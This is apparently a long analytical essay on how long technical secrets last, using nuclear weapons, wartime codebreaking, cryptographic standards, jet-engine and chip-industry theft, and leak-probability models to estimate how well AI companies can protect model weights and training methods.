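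Secrecy about how to make fissile material has been more useful, as Khan's theft shows. Without the stolen designs and the list of suppliers, Pakistan would probably have taken much longer, and Iran and Libya would have had less to buy. But many countries got their start with deliberate help from other governments. France helped Israel build its reactor, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor supplied by Canada.

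#### Scarce material

Building a bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large, expensive plants. A thief who copies the drawings still has to make or obtain this material for each bomb.

Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to plutonium. Very few companies can make them, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. But companies sell them in huge numbers for ordinary purposes, which makes smuggling easier, and the number needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed every eight months, it will fall 64-fold in four years, about as long as the American atomic monopoly lasted. Physics sets a minimum for the amount of plutonium in a bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights can also skip training, the step that needs the most chips.

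#### Inspections

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear materials. Inspectors weigh and seal these materials and can notice when some are missing. The system makes cheating slower and riskier, but it has failed at times. Iraq hid a weapons programme until its defeat in 1991, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

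No international agency has similar powers over AI. One could help monitor data centres, which are large and use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could at least find them and ask what they were for. It couldn't account for model weights in the same way, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Training a model also releases nothing into the atmosphere that an aircraft could collect as evidence.

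#### Treaties and alliances

Many countries could build nuclear weapons and have decided not to. Japan has tonnes of separated plutonium and excellent engineers. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Taiwan and South Korea gave up early programmes under American pressure. These countries decided against nuclear weapons because they had promised not to build them, feared the consequences of doing so, or relied on an ally's protection, not because they lacked a secret.

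AI differs from nuclear weapons most in how little holds countries back from building it. No treaty limits who may develop the most capable models, and a country gains little by holding back while others go ahead. Unlike a bomb, a good AI model has millions of customers, so companies and governments want one even if they have no enemies. An ally could offer access to its models, as allies offered protection to countries without the bomb, and some countries might accept. But they would then depend on that ally for a technology they use every day, which would give them a stronger reason to want their own than most of them ever had to want a bomb.

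## Secrets that lasted, and stolen designs that could not be used

Soviet spies had the design of the atomic bomb before the Americans tested it. But Britain hid its breaking of German ciphers from Germany until the war ended, and from the public for almost thirty years more. Cases like this are the best evidence that secrecy doesn't always fail. Other evidence comes from thieves who stole a design but couldn't build what it described.

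### Secrets that held for years

| Secret | Who knew | Were outsiders looking? | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain could read German ciphers | About 10,000 people at Bletchley Park, and others elsewhere | Germany investigated several times | To the end of the war; until 1974 for the public | A retired officer's book |
| How the US Navy detected submarines with pulses of sound | Unknown, but many laboratory staff and sailors | Yes | Years of development before the war | Use in battle |
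| Public-key encryption | A few British and American officials | A few academics | Four to seven years | Academics invented it too |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers | A small team at IBM and an unknown number at the NSA | Yes, many | About 16 years | Academics discovered it too |
| How the NSA made its elliptic-curve seeds | Two engineers, who forgot | Yes, later for a cash prize | 26 years after publication | An AI model worked it out |

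Bletchley Park was the country house where Britain broke the ciphers of Enigma, the machine that German forces used to scramble their radio messages. Most of the 10,000 people there saw only a small part of the work. Commanders who received the decoded messages had to hide their source. Before attacking a supply convoy, the British would often send an aircraft over it so that the Germans would think the aircraft had found it.

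German officers did suspect that their cipher was not secure. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, had it examined more than once, and his experts kept telling him it was safe. In 1943 German forces captured two leaders of the Polish team that had first broken Enigma before the war. The two men admitted their early success but persuaded their interrogators that later changes to the machine had defeated them.

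John Cairncross, a Soviet agent, worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943 and passed decoded messages to Moscow. But the secret held against Germany, and that mattered because Germany could have changed its ciphers. When the German submarine fleet added a fourth rotor to its Enigma machines as a precaution in February 1942, Bletchley couldn't read the fleet's messages for about ten months.

An AI company would struggle to reproduce these conditions. Bletchley's staff wanted to win a war and couldn't resign to work for the other side. Britain also sold no product that the Germans could examine.

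Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the Second World War, told a meeting of newspaper editors in 1948 that the idea that no secret lasts long "flies in the face of the facts", according to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*. As an example, he said the United States had spent years learning to detect submarines by their echoes and was fortunate that the secret had held. The opposite view was common. Two years earlier the military journalist Hanson Baldwin had written that "no military secrets can long be kept", though he added that their importance nearly always has a time limit.

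Bush's example is weaker than Bletchley. Britain had similar equipment, and its navy had boasted about it before the war. A submarine's crew can also hear the pulses through the hull, and German engineers developed rubber coatings and bubble-making decoys to defeat them. The secret the Americans protected was probably how well their equipment performed. That was still worth protecting because it would have helped the Germans design better countermeasures. Bush also had a reason to stress success, since he wanted editors to print less.

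#### Two secrets in cryptography

With older ciphers, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages. Public-key encryption removes that step. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a different key that unlocks it. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rediscovered Cocks's method in 1977.

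Nobody seems to have leaked the British work, and GCHQ acknowledged it only in December 1997, a month after Ellis died. But the agency had made little use of the method, partly because computers were too slow, so it gained very little from keeping the secret. Meanwhile, academics turned the same idea into the basis of internet commerce.

Differential cryptanalysis was more useful to the people who kept it secret. IBM designed DES, the cipher that the US government adopted as a standard in 1977, and its team knew of the attack by 1974, when nobody had described it in public. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the encrypted versions differ. An ideal cipher would make every difference equally likely, but in a real one some turn up slightly more often, and with enough pairs this bias reveals parts of the key. IBM's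 designers chose the cipher's substitution tables to keep the bias small, and kept the reason for their choice secret at the NSA's request.

Outsiders studied those tables for years, partly because they suspected the NSA of hiding a weakness in them. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990. Their best version needed about 140 trillion (2^47) chosen messages to break DES, while guessing the key would take 256 times as many tries on average. DES resisted the attack so well that people guessed its designers had known about it, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed this in 1994.

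DES is evidence against the view that a published product soon reveals the ideas behind it. It was public for 13 years, and experts looking for a hidden reason behind its tables guessed wrong. However, few people outside government worked on ciphers in the 1970s. Many thousands of people now work on language models, and they matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months.

### A secret that its owner lost

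In 2000 the American standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to sign messages and agree on keys. To show that nobody had chosen a curve for a hidden weakness, its designers started from an arbitrary number called a seed, scrambled it with a standard function and calculated part of the curve's formula from the result. This is reassuring only if nobody chose the seed to produce a weak curve. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) notes that the NSA supplied the seeds without explanation.

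According to *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026), two NSA engineers made the seeds in the late 1990s, and neither could later remember how. One of them, Jerry Solinas, thought he had scrambled a joke along the lines of "Jerry deserves a raise", but his computer had since been replaced, and none of the phrases he tried produced the right numbers. In 2023, the year Solinas died, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a prize of $12,288 for the original phrases, or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, he invited password crackers to try huge numbers of English sentences.

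In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke. It found the answer in under 30 minutes, according to *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026). The engineers' program had started from the time on the computer's clock, not from a phrase. It fed the time into an ordinary random number generator and tested the output 20 bytes at a time until it found a seed that gave a valid curve. Valsorda reproduced the result with his own program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the clock was at 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, and the program used the 1,842nd seed it tried. It remains unclear why about half the seeds that pass every known test never appeared in the standard.

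A seed is 160 bits long, so there are 2^160 possible seeds, far too many to search. But 1997 and 1998 together contain only about 63 million seconds. None of the published curves needed more than 7,026 attempts, so checking every second of those two years means testing at most about 440 billion seeds, which ordinary computers can do. People failed because they relied on Solinas's honest but mistaken memory and searched among English sentences.

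The answer also makes a deliberate weakness very unlikely. Even if the NSA could have chosen any second in a two-year period and any of the first 16 usable seeds, it would have had only about a billion options, or 30 bits. The best-known theory of how it might have planted a weakness needed 70 bits, about a trillion times as many options.

The episode is mostly evidence about secrets that last only because nobody has tried the right explanation. It is weak evidence about how well an organisation can guard a secret, since the NSA had lost this one itself. AI models can try many explanations quickly, including dull ones that people pass over in favour of a good story. This secret was unusually vulnerable to that kind of search because anyone with the right guess could confirm it within minutes. A company, however, may need an expensive training run of its own to confirm a guess about how a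 rival trained its model.

### Knowledge that is not in the documents

The engineers forgot a procedure that they could have written down in a few lines, but other knowledge is hard to write down at all. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, and therefore copy. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. People usually learn it by working beside someone who already has it.

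In a 1995 study, later a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the two sociologists looked for tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design. They interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a newcomer with a good physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty to seventy good designers. One of them tried to write a secret textbook containing everything he knew but gave up because, he said, "it's too dynamic".

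Computers hadn't replaced this judgement. The laboratories' simulation programs had up to a million lines of code, but designers said the programs left out major pieces of physics, and they considered a prediction within 25 per cent of the measured yield pretty good. Manufacturing required judgement too. When a part arrived with a scratch, somebody had to decide whether it would affect the bomb. Designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon.

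Livermore's own start shows that documents can't supply everything a weapons lab needs. Its staff had access to the plans and data of Los Alamos, which had been making bombs for years. Even so, Livermore's first two tests, in spring 1953, both failed badly, and the first left the tower holding the bomb standing. Its first successful test came in March 1955. But Livermore had deliberately tried new designs instead of copying old ones, so its failures partly reflect ambition.

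Britain took five years to copy the American atomic bomb, longer than the original had taken, even though more than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. After the war they wrote a manual from memory, which they hoped would spare them most of the work. Planners in 1944 had expected all of Britain's atomic research to need fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 it had more than 5,000. The moulded explosives around the bomb's core kept shrinking unevenly, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

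MacKenzie and Spinardi note limits to this argument. Some designers were arguing against a nuclear test ban at the time, so they had a reason to say that calculations weren't enough. The historical timings include the work of making plutonium or uranium, so they can't show how long design alone takes. The Soviet Union, France and China also succeeded with their first tests without much personal contact with experienced bomb designers, which is hard to explain if outsiders can't master the skill without a teacher. The young physicists who designed a bomb for Livermore from public information had to produce only "a credible weapon design", according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, and never had to build it.

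Missing skill seems to cause delays. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, calls its absence a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. He also points out that equipment can replace skill. When biologists first used PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands". Now laboratories buy a machine that someone with a little training can run.

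### Why China took so long to copy jet engines

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) extends the argument to conventional weapons. A country that starts late gains from copying a foreign design only if it can quickly acquire the industry needed to use it and if the know-how behind the design spreads easily. Both conditions held around 1900. Japan mostly sailed British-built warships in 1905, but by 1913 it had two that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

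Weapons have since become far more complicated. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Three hundred components form about 45,000 pairs that might interfere with each other, while 300,000 form about 45 billion. Most of those pairs never affect each other, but the engineers who built the aircraft have learned which ones do, and much of that knowledge isn't in the drawings.

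Jet engines are the clearest case. The gas in a modern fighter engine is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades it flows past. The blades survive because the manufacturer grows each one as a single crystal, with channels inside for cooling air, and coats it with ceramic. A thief can measure a finished blade and analyse the metal, but can't tell from it how fast the mould cooled or why the maker rejected earlier ones. Gilli and Gilli cite a warning that even a difference of a tenth of a millimetre in an engine part can significantly affect the whole system.

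China had trouble making a foreign engine even when it acquired the design legally. In 1975 it bought a licence from Rolls-Royce to make the Spey, an engine from the 1960s. The deal included drawings and technical help. Chinese engineers had assembled and tested several by 1980, but China didn't approve a fully Chinese-made version until about 2003. It began work on a more modern fighter engine, the WS-10, in the 1980s, and was still buying Russian engines for its fighters thirty years later. Warrior Maven's *China’s Air Force Is Powerful But There Is One Giant Problem* describes an air force that had copied the shape of nearly every modern fighter it flew, but lacked the test data and supporting industry to make good engines.

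Stealth aircraft are a similar case. A Soviet physicist published the theory of reducing radar reflections in 1962, and Russia and China examined the wreck of an American F-117 shot down over Serbia in 1999. Twenty years later the United States was still unrivalled in stealth technology, according to The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019).

These judgements are now dated. By the early 2020s, China was building its J-20 stealth fighter in large numbers with improved versions of the WS-10, and it has since introduced a stronger engine. Submarines were already a partial exception. CSIS's *Does China's New J-20 Stealth Fighter Have American Technology?* notes that China made its nuclear submarines quieter in roughly half the time the United States and the Soviet Union took, and suggests that espionage helped. Gilli and Gilli were right that theft couldn't quickly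 give China a good engine. But a lead of a few decades isn't permanent, and a country that keeps practising acquires its own tacit knowledge.

### Copies that worked

Other copiers did much better. In 1944 several American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet Union kept three intact ones. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy them. Engineers took one apart and drew every piece, used another for training and left the third whole for reference. Hundreds of factories made the parts. American sheet metal came in fractions of an inch that no Soviet mill produced, so the engineers had to recalculate the strength of many parts in metric thicknesses.

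The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, less than two years after the order, and weighed only about one per cent more than the original. The Soviet Union built more than 800. But the B-29 had first flown in 1942, and by the time the Tu-4 was ready in numbers, jet fighters were making such bombers obsolete. The project's more lasting benefit was probably that it forced Soviet industry to learn to make modern materials and instruments.

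Tupolev succeeded partly because he had complete aircraft. He could test a copied part against the real one, which nobody can do with a drawing. Soviet factories also had much of the skill they needed, because they had built American transport planes and aircraft engines under licence in the 1930s. For the bomber's engine, they used a Soviet design related to those American engines. China lacked comparable experience with jet engines.

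#### Chips and the people who make them

Computer chips should be hard to copy, since making one takes hundreds of steps and a small error in any step can ruin the chip. Thefts in the industry have had very different results, and the most successful thieves usually hired people as well as taking files.

In its early years SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, hired more than 100 employees from its Taiwanese rival TSMC. TSMC accused SMIC of stealing trade secrets and received $175 million in a 2005 settlement. It sued again, and in a 2009 settlement received another $200 million and a stake in SMIC. SMIC had started production quickly but stayed years behind TSMC. It advanced faster after 2017, when it recruited Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director. By 2022 it was making 7-nanometre chips, which TSMC had introduced in 2018.

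Liang had already worked for Samsung. TSMC sued him over its trade secrets, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung was mass-producing a new generation of chips slightly ahead of TSMC. Samsung was a strong company before he arrived, so nobody can say how much he contributed to this.

Samsung has lost secrets too. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the transfer of its memory-chip methods to the Chinese company CXMT, and said one engineer had copied hundreds of production steps by hand. The prosecutors believe the material helped CXMT become the first Chinese company to make that generation of memory chip, in 2023. In another case, prosecutors accused a former Samsung executive of taking factory plans to build a duplicate plant in the Chinese city of Xi'an, but the investment fell through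 and the plant was never built.

The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Former employees of an American subsidiary took source code for software that corrects those patterns and used it at a start-up called XTAL, which soon had a competing product. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against XTAL, which was by then bankrupt. Copying ASML's most advanced machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, has been much slower. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had a prototype that produced the light but had not yet made working chips. ASML took nearly twenty years to get from its first prototype to commercial production.

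ASML's two losses offer the most useful contrast for AI. The software worked for its new owners almost at once, but the machine needed mirrors and light sources that very few people know how to make.

### Which group AI belongs to

Stolen model weights are easier to use than the bomber Tupolev copied, and tacit knowledge offers them almost no protection. A copied file is identical to the original, so the thief has no parts to remake or metal to match, and further copies cost only the storage. A developer's newest model may depend on unusual in-house software, but programmers who had no part in making LLaMA soon had it running on laptops.

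The difficulty of using a stolen design offers more protection for training code and methods. Code written inside a large company usually relies on other internal systems that a thief may not have. The company's engineers also know things that the code doesn't contain, such as which warnings to ignore, which data caused trouble last time and when a training run that seems to be failing will recover by itself. A thief without that experience could waste a very expensive run.

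Even so, training code is probably closer to ASML's software than to a jet engine. An engineer can try stolen code on a small model and see within hours whether it works, whereas testing an engine part can take months. Much of the basic skill is also no longer needed, as happened with PCR, because free software packages now do work that once required specialists. The most likely thieves, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, would also have far more relevant experience than Libya had with its centrifuges.

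Capable AI assistants may make stolen designs easier to use. Suppose a stolen training recipe leaves out 20 small decisions, and an engineer guesses each one correctly nine times in ten. The chance of getting all 20 right at the first attempt is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If an assistant raised the success rate for each decision to 97 per cent, the overall chance would rise to about 54 per cent. The assistant could also run small experiments overnight to find the mistakes. Anthropic says Alibaba has already used Claude to help build its training systems.

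An AI assistant learns mostly from what people have written, so it may lack the same unwritten knowledge that the thief lacks. But AI developers' working habits are putting more of that knowledge in writing. An engineer who once would have stopped a training run on instinct may now discuss the decision with an AI assistant first, and the company's systems may keep the conversation. A thief who took a year of these records along with the code would have something much closer to the experience of working there.

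Tacit knowledge protects a company better against hackers than against recruiters. Thefts in the chip industry suggest that a rival with money will hire someone who has the skill, and AI companies compete fiercely for one another's staff.

### The secrets that nobody can count

Together, these cases make secrecy look worse than it is, because people can study a secret only after it has come out. Imagine 100 secrets that began in 1990. Fifty leaked after five years, 25 after thirty, and nobody outside has yet heard of the other 25. A historian in 2026 who averaged the 75 known cases would conclude that a secret lasts about 13 years. The hidden 25 have already lasted 36 years, so the average for all 100 is at least 19 years and still rising.

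People can also make the opposite error and count a stolen secret as one that was kept. Until Cairncross's spying came to light, anyone would have counted Bletchley as a secret that no foreign power had penetrated. A careful thief leaves the owner believing the secret is safe, and a company that uses a rival's method well may never have to explain where it came from.

Stolen designs are hard to count for a similar reason. Prosecutors and journalists notice a copy when it competes with the original, as CXMT's memory chips do. If a company steals a process but drops it after failing for three years to make it work, the victim may never find out. Such failures could therefore be far more common than the known cases suggest. But some countries and companies that appear to have caught up on their own may have used stolen designs without anyone discovering it.

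## Estimating how long a secret will last

A company deciding how much to spend on secrecy needs a rough estimate of how long a secret will last, but nobody has a representative sample of past secrets to base one on. The company can ask people who have spent their careers around secrets, and it can also count the people who know a secret and estimate how often such people talk.

### Five years on average, but only one to rely on

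The Defense Science Board (1970), a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, relied on experience. The nine members of its Task Force on Secrecy all had backgrounds in science or engineering. The chairman, Frederick Seitz, had co-written the accurate 1946 forecast of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Other members included Edward Teller, co-inventor of the American hydrogen bomb, and William McLean, who had led the design of the Sidewinder missile. The task force also consulted Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear propulsion programme.

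The Pentagon wanted to know how long classified information would stay unknown to potential enemies. The task force estimated that tightly controlled information would stay secret "on the average, for perhaps five years", but advised against relying on more than one year for anything vital. According to the report's summary, however, classified information is unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years, which makes five years sound more like a maximum than an average. The task force didn't explain the difference and gave no data for either version, so the figure is only an informed guess.

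The task force argued that a capable group can often rediscover technical information once it decides the effort is worthwhile. Britain and China had both developed hydrogen bombs quickly, despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy. The task force also noted that officials and journalists frequently disclosed classified material, and claimed that nobody had ever kept a truly important discovery secret. But in 1970 the public still didn't know about the best counterexample, Britain's reading of Germany's wartime ciphers.

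The task force thought secrecy worked best close to production, for detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques. It wanted basic research to be open, because secrecy also slows down the people who own the secret. It credited the release of wartime research in 1946 with greatly improving American computers and microwave electronics. It suggested that the government might classify 90 per cent less technical information and put an expiry date of one to five years on most of the rest. It warned that even a well-kept lead would be temporary "unless each advance is followed by another".

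An AI company following this advice would worry more about its working code, exact settings and records of failed runs than about the general idea behind a training method. That seems sensible, since the general idea is what rivals are most likely to come up with on their own.

Vannevar Bush had been more hopeful in 1948, when he cited submarine detection as a secret that had held for years. John Foster, who had requested the task force's report as the Pentagon's research director, objected to setting a standard number. He told a Senate subcommittee in 1974 that there could be "no magic formula" for how long to keep something classified, because he thought it depended on the state of technology, each side's intelligence work, political events and much else. His view is supported by FAS's guide to classification, where some conventional weapons technology is said to go out of date in about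 five years, while the government has kept some nuclear information classified for more than forty.

Foster was right that no single number fits every secret, but a formula can still be useful if its inputs vary by secret.

### Counting the people who know

Arvin Quist, a research scientist who became a specialist in classification, proposed such a formula in the early 1990s in *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*. It estimates the chance that a secret reaches a hostile government by a particular route:

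*P* = *k* × *N* × *C* × *R* × *D* × *U* × *A*

| Factor | Meaning | Quist's rough values |
|---|---|---|
| *k* | Chance that a person gives the secret away | 1 in 100,000 for spying; 1 in 1,000 for a careless remark to an outsider; 1 in 100 for careless talk between colleagues |
| *N* | Number of people who know the secret | Depends on the project |
| *C* | Letters, talks or conversations per person per year | Depends on the project |
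| *R* | Chance that a security reviewer misses the secret | 1 with no review; 1 in 100 after one review of a document; 1 in 100,000 after two |
| *D* | Copies or listeners per communication | 1 for a private chat; thousands for a journal article |
| *U* | Chance that a copy reaches someone not entitled to it | 1 if an outsider is the intended recipient; 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 for talk in public places |
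| *A* | Chance that this person passes it to the hostile government | 1 in 100,000 for a random person; up to 1 in 10 if spies are collecting the project's papers |

A spy needs only one message and doesn't show it to a reviewer, so every factor except *k* and *N* equals 1. If 1,000 people know the secret, the chance that one of them is a spy is about 1 per cent.

Quist based the figure of 1 in 100,000 on the publicly known spies among Americans with security clearances in recent decades, and thought it might be wrong by a factor of ten. It isn't a yearly rate. Quist also quotes a better basis for estimating one, which is that the Defense Department had 93 detected spies on record for about 1978 to 1988. If we assume a round four million people held clearances throughout that decade, about two in a million were caught each year. The number who spied without getting caught is unknown.

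Most of the risks in the formula grow in proportion to the number of people who know the secret. The risk from careless talk within a project grows faster because it takes two people to talk, and a group of *N* people contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. Any pair may discuss their work in a restaurant where a stranger can hear. When a project grows from 100 people to 1,000, the number of pairs rises from 4,950 to 499,500, so this risk increases about a hundredfold.

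The square can't hold at every size, because nobody on a project of 10,000 people chats with all the others. Quist suggested treating the number as if it stopped growing at around 100. But within a group small enough for everyone to meet, each newcomer adds more risk than the last. Dividing 1,000 people into ten isolated groups of 100 cuts the number of pairs by about 90%, to 49,500. On Quist's reasoning, compartments also give strangers fewer conversations to overhear.

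The formula is much better at comparing risks than at predicting dates. According to Quist's table of estimates, the chance that one unguarded conversation between colleagues reaches a hostile government is between one in 100,000 and one in a trillion. If each pair in a group of 100 people has one such conversation a year, the annual risk of a leak through talk ranges from about one in 200 million to 5 per cent, which is fifty times the risk from spies. Quist accepted that the inputs were too uncertain to set a declassification date, but concluded that warning staff about careless talk might be very productive.

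### A leak rate from three scandals

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to measure the leak rate from real events. He wanted to know how long the many people involved could keep quiet if a conspiracy theory were true, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. He used three American scandals in which an employee had exposed an organisation's secret: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory.

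For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time the secret came out, and worked backwards to a yearly rate per person. PRISM stayed secret for about six years at an agency with 30,000 employees, which gives roughly four leaks per million people per year. Tuskegee gives almost the same rate. The FBI case also stayed secret for six years but involved only about 500 people, so its rate is 60 times as high. Even at the lowest rate, a group could have no more than 1,257 members if it wanted to keep its risk of exposure below 5 per cent for ten years.

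A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the paper's equation wrongly let the chance that a secret had ever leaked fall over time for shrinking groups. Grimes (2016) fixed the equation in *Correction*, and the results for groups of constant size still stand. Another commenter objected that three cases with such different rates couldn't support a general figure. The journal's editor replied that such an estimate was better than none.

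Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes the more damaging objection that Grimes studied only secrets that came out, which makes people seem more likely to leak than they are. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted the whole staff of each organisation, although most of them probably knew nothing. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, makes the same point about staff numbers for the moon landings, where Grimes assumed that all 411,000 people working for NASA at its peak would have known about a hoax.

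Leaving out secrets that held makes the estimated leak rate too high, while counting people who didn't know the secret makes it too low. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 employees knew about PRISM, each of them was 100 times as likely to leak as Grimes calculated. He deliberately used large headcounts to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt, so his lowest rate may well be too low, by an unknown amount. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reuses that lowest rate without adding any new cases.

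Hagen also objects that leaks often fail to expose a secret. An AT&T technician, Mark Klein, described the NSA's access to the company's network in 2006, seven years before Snowden's leaks, and little came of it. A group of Black professionals sent an editorial about the Tuskegee study to two leading newspapers, which did nothing with it.

This objection is weaker for technical secrets. A rival doesn't have to convince the public that a training method is real, because it can test the method itself. But the people in Grimes's cases were exposing wrongdoing, and few employees would feel morally obliged to reveal a way to train models more cheaply. Employees might reveal it for money or a better job, but Grimes's rates are very weak evidence of how often that happens.

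### A worked example

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a chance *p* of leaking it in any year. One person stays quiet for a year with probability 1 − *p*, so *N* people all stay quiet for *t* years with probability (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*). When *p* is small, this is very close to e^(−*pNt*).

The table gives the chance that a secret survives five years. The middle column uses an illustrative leak rate of one person in 10,000 each year. The other columns use the lowest and highest rates Grimes calculated.

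| People who know | *p* = 1 in 244,000 | *p* = 1 in 10,000 | *p* = 1 in 4,080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% | 95% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 61% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 90% | 8% | 0.2% |

For 5,000 people at the middle rate, Grimes's own equation gives 14 per cent instead of 8, because it caps the expected number of leaks at one a year. The choice of *p* matters far more than the choice of equation, since it can change the answer from almost certain survival to almost certain loss.

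The same reasoning helps reconcile the task force's two figures. If a secret lasts five years on average and the risk is the same every year, the chance of losing it in the first year is 18 per cent. Anyone who can't accept a risk of nearly one in five shouldn't count on the secret lasting even a year.

#### Adding independent discovery

Outsiders can also end a secret by working it out themselves. If they do this at a yearly rate *m*, the total rate becomes *pN* + *m*, and the secret lasts 1/(*pN* + *m*) years on average.

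With 1,000 people at the middle rate, *pN* is 0.1. If *m* is 0.5, meaning that rivals would need two years on average to make the discovery, the secret lasts about 1.7 years. Stopping every leak would extend that to 2 years, a gain of only four months.

Security helps more when leaks are the main danger. If 5,000 people know the secret, *pN* rises to 0.5 and the secret lasts one year on average, so ending all leaks would double its life. For a model's exact weights, *m* is practically zero, because nobody will arrive at the same numbers by chance. Rivals can get the weights only through a leak or a theft, though they can make them obsolete by training a better model.

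The rate of independent discovery also changes over time. It may be low while a company uses a method only internally, then jump when a product shows that the method works, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's first reasoning model. If *m* rose from 0.2 to 2 at launch, the average time rivals needed to find the method would fall from five years to six months. The launch date would then affect how long the secret lasted more than almost anything the security team did.

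### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula gives everyone the same chance of leaking. This is false, but it need not change the forecast much. If ten people out of 1,000 each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a year and the rest have none, *pN* is still 0.1. But the difference matters a great deal for what the company should do. Cutting the access list in half at random would halve the risk on average, while removing those ten people would eliminate it. Vetting is meant to identify them, but nobody knows how well it works.

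Each person may also be more likely to leak when the group is larger. Quist cites an official's remark that the Justice Department probably won't investigate a leak if several hundred people had access to the information, because it can't investigate them all thoroughly. A would-be leaker in a large group therefore has less to fear.

Another problem is that spies don't appear at random. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Of the 67 who began after 1989, 60 per cent volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited about a quarter, and friends or relatives recruited the others. These are only the people whom the authorities identified, and three-quarters of them had already passed on information.

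Volunteers fit the formula fairly well, since a larger staff is likely to include more of them. Recruits don't, because an intelligence service looks for people with access to what it wants and can keep trying until one agrees. For a secret known to 20 people, the formula gives a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent at the middle rate. But if a foreign service approaches three of them each year, with a 10 per cent chance of success each time, the yearly risk is 27 per cent. A short access list helps, because the company can watch 20 people more closely than 1,000, but the risk is still much higher than the formula's estimate.

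The formula also treats each secret separately, although one theft may take them all. A company with ten secrets, each with a 10 per cent chance of loss in a year, can expect to lose an average of one a year. If the losses are independent, it will lose at least one secret in about two years out of three but will almost never lose all ten together. If all ten are on the same server, it may lose nothing for nine years and then lose all ten at once. The average is the same, but in most years the company with one server would believe that its security was excellent.

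A hacker who breaks into that server can take the secrets even if nobody who knows them talks. The total rate therefore needs a third term, *h*, for break-ins, and the average life becomes 1/(*pN* + *m* + *h*). Giving fewer people access may reduce *h* a little, because hackers have fewer accounts to steal, but won't bring it to zero.

Finally, many leaks don't end a secret. Quist's guide describes the favourable case in which leaks come in small pieces, far apart and partly wrong. A rival that hears one true detail about a training method may still need months to work out the rest. In that case the leak raises *m*.

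### The missing numbers for AI companies

AI companies don't publish how many people know a particular method, and a current access list would leave out former employees who still know it. If 200 people know a method, and each year a fifth of them leave and are replaced by newcomers who learn it, then after five years 400 people will know it, and half of them will work elsewhere.

The leak rate is even harder to estimate. Quist's figure comes from government staff who had passed background checks and could face long prison sentences for espionage. Most AI researchers have no security clearance, and many move between competing companies. Court cases such as Linwei Ding's can't provide a leak rate for these researchers. It is also unclear whether to count it as a leak when a researcher takes no files to a rival but remembers which experiments failed.

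Quist assumed that a random stranger who overhears a secret has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a spy, which looks far too low for the AI industry. At a party for AI researchers in San Francisco, the listener might well work for a competitor and could use a good idea at work the next day. Raising the chance to 1 in 10 makes the estimated risk from overheard talk 10,000 times as high.

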